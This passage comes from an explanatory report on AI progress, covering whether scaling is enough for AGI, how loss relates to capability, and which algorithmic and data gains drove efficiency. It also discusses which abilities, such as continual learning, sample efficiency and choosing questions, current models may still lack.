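| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, had a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicted text better, but it scored 12 points lower. Lorica attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, scored 130, 133 and 140 despite almost identical losses.

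Ivanov tried to estimate how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%) was not explained by lower loss. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading commercial models.

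The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change. METR's researchers suggest, as Techkoll explains, that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model that notices its own mistakes can benefit from 50,000 words of reasoning, while one that doesn't may stray from the problem. Capability tests usually let models write at length, so the indices could have risen steadily throughout if OpenAI's models improved mostly at using long reasoning until 2025 and then mostly at prediction.

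This is still a hypothesis, but it would save much of Pachocki's argument. Long reasoning might work only because the underlying predictor is already good, and a better predictor might get more out of the same reasoning. The model behind OpenAI's wave of mathematical results had both a good predictor and long reasoning. But under this hypothesis, loss alone would no longer be a measure of intelligence. Ivanov gives a contrived but valid example in which a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet could still be as capable as you like.

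### How much of the progress was scale?

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He helped discover the scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has no obvious reason to play down scale. But he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he says public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

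A total of 10²⁶ operations is only about five times what outside estimates give for GPT-4, from 2023, which is about 2 × 10²⁵. Under the 2022 formula, five times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. The GPT-4 estimate could be wrong, and so could the formula for models this large. But GPT-4 could write a short program, while the Claude models of 2026 can rewrite a large one over several days, and that difference is far too big to be explained by a fivefold increase in compute.

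Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The run used around half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost roughly $500,000. With ten times as much compute, Magic's model predicted text better than any base model available for download. But both companies were training networks to predict text, so in the terms of the formula, Magic lowered the penalties for a given amount of compute without changing the basic aim.

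The "same simple method" has changed a good deal, and scaling it up has also taken research. Patel and Han argue that better network designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. As runs grow, the numbers inside the network can grow uncontrollably, or the chips can run out of memory, and researchers have to solve each problem. Running 2019 software on 100 times as many chips would mostly have produced failed training runs.

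Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods as well as to train the final model. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, so testing an idea properly can take a lot of compute. A company with more computers can try more ideas at a realistic size. Some of those ideas would not have been found without the compute, so it is hard to credit progress to either compute or ideas alone.

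### Is scale enough?

The evidence so far is mostly against the claim that "scale is enough", if that means the 2022 recipe would have led to AGI with sufficient hardware. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test, and a smaller improvement in training method beat it. Ilya Sutskever, who did as much as anyone at OpenAI to promote scaling, told Patel in November 2025 that he didn't think another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and that AI was returning to an "age of research". Progress in 2026 has been faster than that remark might suggest, but Kaplan's account of where it came from is quite consistent with Sutskever's view.

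Pachocki expects the aim of predicting text to stay the same, but he also expects new breakthroughs in how people train predictors. That position has held up well so far. Twenty years of attempts to design a mind from separate parts produced much less than one general predictor did, and the leading companies have not had to abandon prediction to keep improving their models. Larsen and colleagues go further and think it plausible that later stages of training could turn existing pretrained networks into superhuman AI researchers.

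But the more improvements to the method a defender of scale allows, the less they disagree with someone who thinks AGI needs many more ideas. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. Sutton would approve of it as a simple, general method that improves with computation, but it is also a second method with a different aim, and it produced much of the progress that didn't show up in the loss curve.

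Another reason to doubt that prediction alone is enough is that even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes. A network that reached the lowest error the scaling law allows would give every possible next word exactly the right probability, and it would encode an enormous amount of knowledge. But given the first half of a weak student's proof, it would continue with the mistakes a weak student tends to make, because those are the most likely next words. Somebody would still have to get it to write the correct proof instead.

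## Has progress come from a few big ideas or many small ones?

Kaplan credits better methods with most of the recent growth in AI capabilities, but those methods could be two or three large ideas or several hundred small ones. If most of the growth came from a few large ideas, one more might be enough for AGI, though nobody could say when it would come. If most of it came from small improvements, progress should be steadier, and a single insight is unlikely to be enough.

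Researchers measure an improvement in methods or data by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is 4. Researchers usually multiply separate gains, so they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a fourfold gain counts twice as much as a twofold one.

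In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used hundreds of published language models to estimate that the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. Estimates like this usually treat any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as progress in methods, so they give a total without breaking it down by source. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that extra workers and machines don't explain.

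### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that progress came from. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| What changed | Gain from the modern version |
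|---|---|
| Keeping the numbers in range before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A training rule that adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| A newer formula inside each artificial neuron | 1.17 |
| The schedule for shrinking the steps during training | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined effect was smaller than you would expect from the table. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. In the same way, reversing one change at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

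They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. At this small size, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

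### Gains that grow with scale

Much of the missing factor seems to come from ideas that improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A company that adopts the design early and then buys enough computers for the larger run will see its measured gain rise from 1.1 to 4 without any new idea.

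Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient in their smallest comparison and 29 times as efficient in a larger one. Their fitted curves imply that this advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 77 times at the scale of 2017 and 352 times at the scale of 2023. The gains from smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 barely grew with compute.

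They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023, made up of three factors:

- The transformer contributed 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.
- A better balance between network size and data contributed 3.7, or 16%.
- Everything else they counted contributed 2.6, or 12%. This includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which they took from other research.

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The second partly corrected a mistake. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had led researchers to put most of any extra compute into larger networks, and DeepMind's 2022 work showed that they should increase the data as fast as the network size. The factor of 3.7 depends on the assumption that developers had been following the earlier advice, and for many models nobody outside the company that built them knows whether they were.

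The figure of 352 is also much less certain than it looks. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and would have taken roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves across a 65,000-fold increase in compute. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better at large sizes if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. The transformer's large share of the gain is more believable than the exact multiplier.

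Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, a single old idea can produce a smooth curve of improvement if it is trained with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of identical transformers trained this way would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but would have a constant twofold advantage over a transformer without mixture-of-experts. Smooth curves in other areas of computing may therefore not reflect a steady supply of small ideas. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years.

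Better methods may still account for some of the progress. Davidson points out that the distortion is small if a company compares each year's methods with the previous year's. As an invented example, suppose the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match what the 2026 methods achieve with 3 × 10²⁵, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. If the company then tests the 2026 methods with only the 2025 compute budget, it might find a gain of 2.5-fold, which is still most of the improvement.

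### Better models or better data?

Patel and Han studied the period after the transformer. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, including 2019 recipes with 2025 text and 2025 recipes with 2019 text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because the training texts differed, loss would not have been a fair measure, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

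At the largest budget, six years of better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Patel and Han also explained 88% of the variation in scores by adding one fixed amount for the recipe and another for the data. (Gundlach and colleagues' figure is also 88%, but this is a coincidence.) Better data helped by about the same amount whichever recipe they used.

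The 2019 training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people building these collections were copying text from the whole web, and some were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. This looks much more like many practical improvements than a single discovery.

Patel and Han's comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared, so their result need not contradict the finding that one network design produced most of the gain. In both studies, public changes to the transformer since then saved only a modest amount of compute in small models. The studies differ more on data. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test its effect and allowed for a gain of at most a factor of 3.

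Efficiency multipliers also understate the value of work on models, since they don't count how much that work helped make larger training runs possible. FlashAttention, a faster way of moving data around inside a chip, cuts training time without changing the number of operations, so its multiplier is exactly 1, meaning no gain.

They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. A small network has little capacity, so it needs the best text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection that includes almost anything useful.

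### How much does efficiency improve in a year?

If Patel and Han's two gains multiply, they come to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' total works out at 2.1-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a much higher rate, about sixfold a year.

Their method starts with 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark can compare very old models with new ones, because the old ones get nearly everything wrong or the new ones get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and fit the formula

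expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one three units above it should score 95%. Benchmarks that share some models link the whole scale together, much as chess ratings let you compare players who have never met.

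The rate is probably higher in part because the benchmarks test finished models, so they capture improvements made after pretraining, which the other studies leave out. A single number for capability also hides differences between models. For example, Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predict, and worse on one that uses images.

We can't infer from any of these annual rates how many ideas were involved. A sixfold gain could come from one discovery or from ten improvements of 20% each, which multiply to about six.

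### Could someone have invented the transformer sooner?

The transformer is the best evidence that one idea can matter enormously, so it is worth asking how much of it was new. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017. Nearly every part had an earlier version:

| Part | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2014, added to a translation network that still read word by word |
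| A training rule that adapts the step size for each parameter | 2014 |
| Marking word order with extra numbers | 2015, in "memory networks" |
| Shortcut connections between layers | 2015, in two forms |
| Keeping the numbers in range | 2015, with the transformer's own version following in 2016 |
| Comparing sentences by attention, without reading word by word | 2016 |

The most important step in 2017 was to stop making networks read words in order. According to *Neuron Makers*, a narrative history of the field, Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight researchers behind the transformer, was convinced that this was unnecessary. A network could take in all the words at once and learn which ones mattered to each other. This also let chips process a whole passage in parallel, which made much larger training runs practical. One could reasonably call Uszkoreit's idea the insight and the rest good engineering.

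Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long passages. Patel (2026) summarises this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and uses it to argue that much of AI research consists of connecting existing ideas from neighbouring areas.

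Two years is a slightly generous estimate of how much earlier the transformer could have been invented. In mid-2015, researchers had attention and an early form of shortcut connections, but they would have needed substitutes for the simpler form that the transformer used and for its method of keeping numbers in range. One year earlier looks quite realistic, since almost everything was available by mid-2016.

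Lack of computing power probably wasn't the obstacle either. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so 2015 budgets would have been about a seventeenth of those in 2017. Their curves imply that at 2015 budgets the transformer would have been around 35 times as efficient as an LSTM. Even in their smallest comparison, the transformer outperformed the LSTM by a wide margin, so someone who had built one would probably have noticed the advantage.

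Hindsight makes inventing the transformer look easier than it was, because we now know which of the hundreds of available ideas to combine. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, on Gwern Branwen's website, proposes a tutorial that would rebuild the design step by step from programs that predict a word from the few words before it. Such a tutorial could show that every step is reasonable, but a researcher in 2015 would also have had to reject all the other reasonable steps, including many improvements to the LSTM that turned out not to matter much.

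### Was reasoning a single idea?

The strongest recent candidate for a big idea is using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length. It accounts for much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o, though the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that these scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so an outside check is useful.

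On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51, while GPT-4.5 scores only 2.09. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress. Ho and colleagues also convert capability scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. By their formula, o3 could handle tasks about 15 times as long as GPT-4o could.

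Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate, that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to having ten times as much compute for pretraining. The move was clearly important, but with efficiency improving sixfold a year, a tenfold gain is about 15 months of ordinary progress. This comparison slightly understates the gain from reasoning, because the sixfold trend already includes it, but it also leaves out the extra compute needed to run a model that writes much more.

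nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, makes a case for a larger effect in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI helping with AI research. nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same advance in reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later. If so, one idea doubled the speed of two companies. The timing is awkward, though, because Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the argument requires that the company scaled up the method only some months afterwards.

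As with the transformer, the ingredients were older than the breakthrough. A method for making a network's rewarded actions more likely dates from 1992. By early 2022, researchers at Google had shown that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. That same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model attempt problems, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. Their method was close to the basic idea more than two years before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

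Part of the delay probably came from the models themselves, because trial and reward works only if some trials succeed. If a model makes 64 independent attempts at each problem, with a 5% chance of success each time, it will solve 96% of the problems at least once, and training will have many successes to reward. If its chance is one in 10,000, it will solve fewer than 1% of them, and it will learn nothing from most of the computation. Better pretraining could therefore turn a method that had seemed almost useless into a very good one.

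OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed how it trained o1 and o3. The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is some combination of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and further training on high-quality data. OpenAI, quoted in the forum post *o3 oh my*, describes o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the same approach scaled up further. In *introducing o3 and o4 mini*, OpenAI says it increased the training compute for reinforcement learning by another factor of ten and performance kept improving.

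In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how simple the core of the method could be. It rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers in the right format, without first giving it examples of human reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek did this four months after o1-preview appeared, which suggests that the main obstacle had been knowing that the approach was worth a large investment.

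Reasoning therefore counts as one idea if you describe it as rewarding a model for reasoning that leads to correct answers, but as four or five if you include writing out the steps, collecting problems that a program can check, keeping the training stable and starting from a good enough model. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss curve that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. That other work includes many things, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

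### How large might the next idea be?

The evidence suggests that a few ideas produced most of the measurable gain, and that many small improvements made those ideas usable. The small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested add up to far less than the gain from replacing the LSTM. Researchers spend most of their time on small improvements, though, and progress in training data has probably come from them. Leading companies keep their recent methods secret, so the public studies could be missing both large and small ideas.

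This gives some support to the view that another big idea could matter a great deal, but not to the claim that it would be the last one needed. The transformer is about as good an example of a key insight as the field has produced, but when it appeared in 2017, researchers still didn't know how to balance model size against data, make models follow instructions or train them to reason. Someone who thinks the next big idea will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence needs a reason to expect it to be different.

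The next big idea might also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could make small models worse and large models better. A researcher who tested such a method only on a small model would sensibly abandon it. If AGI depends on one more insight, somebody may already have published it with a disappointing result from a small model, and finding out could take a training run that only a few companies can afford.

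## What do today's systems still lack, and is it one thing?

If AGI is one insight away, the failures of today's best models should have a common cause. Those models' abilities are now extremely uneven. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The agents proved that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point of infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they took 88 hours, sent each other almost 5 million messages and used several million dollars' worth of computing. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

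Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had worked out much of the strategy. They built badly behaved flows by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved ones, but the prize rules require the outside force that stirs the fluid to be smooth, and theirs wasn't. The agents found a way to make the force smooth.

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems with help from various AI models. They had relied heavily on the same strategy. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

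Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* on 24 November that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". The quote is slightly inaccurate, since a different model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, but the contrast is real. A mathematics problem is fully stated from the start, and a program can check the answer. A video editor has to work out what a particular host likes from remarks such as "this bit drags", and remember it a month later.

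### Learning on the job

Patel's original explanation was that the models lack continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his podcast. A new human editor also makes mistakes but learns from being corrected, while the models need the same corrections again. In June 2025 he called their inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever agreed with him some months later.

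Companies freeze a model's parameters before they release it, so it learns nothing from its users, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. Further training could fix this, but it tends to damage old skills when it adjusts the model for a new task, because a network stores all its skills in the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually measure it by training a model on several tasks in a row and then retesting it on the early ones.

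Notes are the main workaround. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory files, summaries and longer inputs will together become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because models are getting better at using all three.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar computer games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The model's parameters were the same both times, so most of the gain came from better memory outside the network.

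A job lasts much longer than a game, though. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 4 million words in a working year. A model that can read a million tokens at once would have to rely on summaries for most of that, and whatever wrote them would have had to guess which remarks would matter later.

Other researchers combine notes with changes to the network. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats the parameters as slow memory and the model's written instructions as fast memory. The instructions absorb the details of a task, so the parameters need to change less. On reasoning tasks, the method was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The model's behaviour also drifted up to 70% less from where it started, and the model learned the next task more easily. This is real progress, but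 it falls far short of learning over several months in a job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and he seems to have been right about notes and memory. But nobody has yet shown that a leading model can keep updating its parameters at work without losing older skills.

### Learning from little data

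Another candidate is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. Patel argued for it in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimating that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than leading models. He estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

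A full million-fold gap needs a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, so the figure is at the high end of his own range. It also leaves out everything people see and touch. Patel thinks that counting the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which makes an enormous difference. The second row below uses totals of 10 billion and 100 billion:

| What the person takes in | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
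|---|---|---|
| Language only | 50,000 times as much | 500,000 times as much |
| Language and the senses | 100 to 1,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that earlier models received 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children do.

Patel prefers the language-only figures because people born blind or deaf lack most of one kind of sensory data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence that the senses don't matter at all, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets answers to questions. Frank lists such social exchange as one possible explanation of the gap, along with the senses and the concepts children already have when they learn words.

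The 2022 scaling formula suggests that larger models could not close the gap. With infinitely many parameters, Chinchilla's parameter penalty of 0.083 would vanish, so its data penalty could rise from 0.163 to about 0.247 without making the model worse. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4.4. Patel, who starts from an ideal balance of size and data, gets a factor of about ten. For a small model trained on a lot of text, such as one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a factor of about 55, but that would only shrink a 50,000-fold gap to about 900-fold.

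The more serious objection is that adults rely on what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish this version, compared with under two for the original. On this view, the fair comparison is between an educated adult and a model already trained on text from the internet.

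Patel answers that models are still slow learners at that stage. An adult who can program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of specialists for each skill they want a model to have, including people who turn old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice problem, while a student would make one or two.

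He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly supplied more and better data. They have had little reason to make training more efficient, because text has been cheap. For example, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text, but fresh text has usually been better value. A company also trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so inefficient training can still be very profitable. The inefficiency matters most for work that nobody can prepare a model for, such as learning one host's taste.

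### Working out unfamiliar rules

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, has argued since 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at a task by training it on enough data. He would instead measure how efficiently a system learns a skill it has not practised, which he thinks requires forming new abstractions on the spot. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

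The first two ARC tests used static puzzles. By spring 2026, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* described the second as almost saturated. The third, released that March, has 135 small games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, but within about six months Astra had reached 99.9%.

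Astra also learned with less trial and error than people do. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. Astra's notes show that it used so few actions partly because it invented a compact shorthand for each game. It used the shorthand to record where things were and which moves would change them, and to plan.

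This is the strongest evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the score doesn't measure how much practice on similar games contributed. Counting actions also leaves out the thinking between them. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. The whole benchmark has 135 games, so that is at least $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13.

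Even so, Chollet's candidate is now a much weaker explanation of what is missing. The difference between people and AI in mastering unfamiliar video games has disappeared for games of this size, so when Patel suggested in November that it was still a key difference, he must have meant longer and messier games.

### Knowing how the physical world behaves

Yann LeCun told a news agency in early 2025 that AI would not reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks the missing piece is a learned world model, which predicts the result of each possible action. The chapter on robots in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) makes a stronger version of this argument. It argues that a system that only reads text or watches video learns which things occur together but not how to act, because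 it never intervenes and sees what changes.

Astra has made this claim harder to defend for simple worlds. ARC Prize designed its third test partly to see whether AI could build a causal model of an unfamiliar environment, and it concludes that Astra can. Astra is built around a language model rather than the architecture LeCun proposes.

Learned world models have also improved. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained one on 2,500 hours of recorded play from the game *Minecraft*. Their program, Dreamer 4, then practised only inside the model's predictions, never in the game itself, and learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions. Earlier methods had used about 100 times as much data and done worse.

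Working in real rooms is much harder for AI. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware can do useful work. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't get AI to do complex, open-ended jobs with the same arms. The AAAI chapter nevertheless found no obstacle in principle and says researchers might already have most of the building blocks.

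Much of this lies outside AGI, which in this report covers only cognitive work. An AI could be a good lawyer without being able to load a dishwasher. But a good deal of office work also involves understanding the physical world. A video editor, for example, has to notice that a guest was about to speak when the shot changed.

### Asking the right question

The remaining candidate is the ability to choose what to work on. In August 2026, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that finding a proof is only one part of mathematics, and that there was very little evidence that AI could do two of the others, asking powerful questions and opening new fields.

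His argument begins with the number of possible questions. The statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out if it worked through the list. Recognising a good question when it came up wouldn't be enough, because there is no time to look at them all, yet a mathematician somehow goes almost straight to the good ones.

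Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in asking the question. If it takes 200 bits to write down a theorem, then the question "is this true?" already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. This shows that a question can be very specific, but not that specific questions are hard to find, since a random string of symbols can contain just as many bits without being anything people would want to ask about.

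His examples of new fields are more persuasive. Nothing stopped the ancient Greeks from developing probability theory, yet nobody did until the seventeenth century. Someone could have explained the central ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. So the obstacle was neither missing knowledge nor long calculations, which AI systems are best at supplying.

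The Navier–Stokes proof, which came about two weeks after Ord's essay, doesn't settle whether AI systems can find good questions. The agents didn't have to find the problem, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had posed it in 2000. The 10,000 agents must have set themselves thousands of smaller questions along the way, which is some evidence that they can. But a question that serves a known goal is easier to judge than one that opens a new field.

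In November, Patel drew a different conclusion from Ord's point. He observed that if AI can't ask powerful questions, then it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, which may therefore matter less than people think. How much it matters depends on the work. Many valuable problems, including many in AI research, have already been posed, but somebody still has to choose which ones to work on.

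Nobody has a good test of this ability, and Ord thinks that is part of the reason to doubt that AI has it. Without a test, developers have no score to train on, so the ability would have to emerge from training on other skills. Patel suggests training a model only on text written before 1700 and seeing how fast it could arrive at general relativity. The model couldn't copy the answer, but today's methods need far more text than survives from that period, so the experiment would also test sample efficiency.

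Founding a field is also too demanding a test for AGI in this report's sense, since most capable mathematicians never do it. A reasonable test is choosing a sensible next question, which any decent doctoral student learns to do.

### How many ideas are left?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives one of the lowest counts of missing innovations. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post written no earlier than November 2025, quotes him as saying that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". He also said his company splits its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he would bet on needing both. The same post quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said only that "it's hard to know what we need". It reasonably warns against confident counts, since anyone who said at GPT-4's release that nothing more was needed would have missed reasoning models and tool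 use.

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins the competitions, but will probably have a worse career than a student who practised for 100 hours and has better judgement. He thinks this weakness is fundamental and that most of the others follow from it.

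In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton argued that the basic ability is learning from the results of one's own actions, throughout life and in pursuit of a goal. He thought that understanding how a squirrel does this would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a small addition. AI systems can now prove theorems, which squirrels can't, without having learned as squirrels do. Sutton could still be right about what remains difficult.

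The clearest change of view in 2026 was Patel's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that if a human-like learner were close, the whole approach of training models on problems with checkable answers was "doomed". He complained that companies were building in one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still says that poor learning holds the models back at work, but he now thinks that AI systems good at checkable problems will be able to find the missing methods themselves.

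Academic researchers were more doubtful, at least in early 2025. For its report, AAAI surveyed its members and the wider field and received 475 responses, two thirds of them from academics and about a fifth from students. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, as the usual summary suggests. Fewer than 475 people may have answered it, because respondents could choose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots. If the AGI questions drew similar numbers, the 76% figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people.

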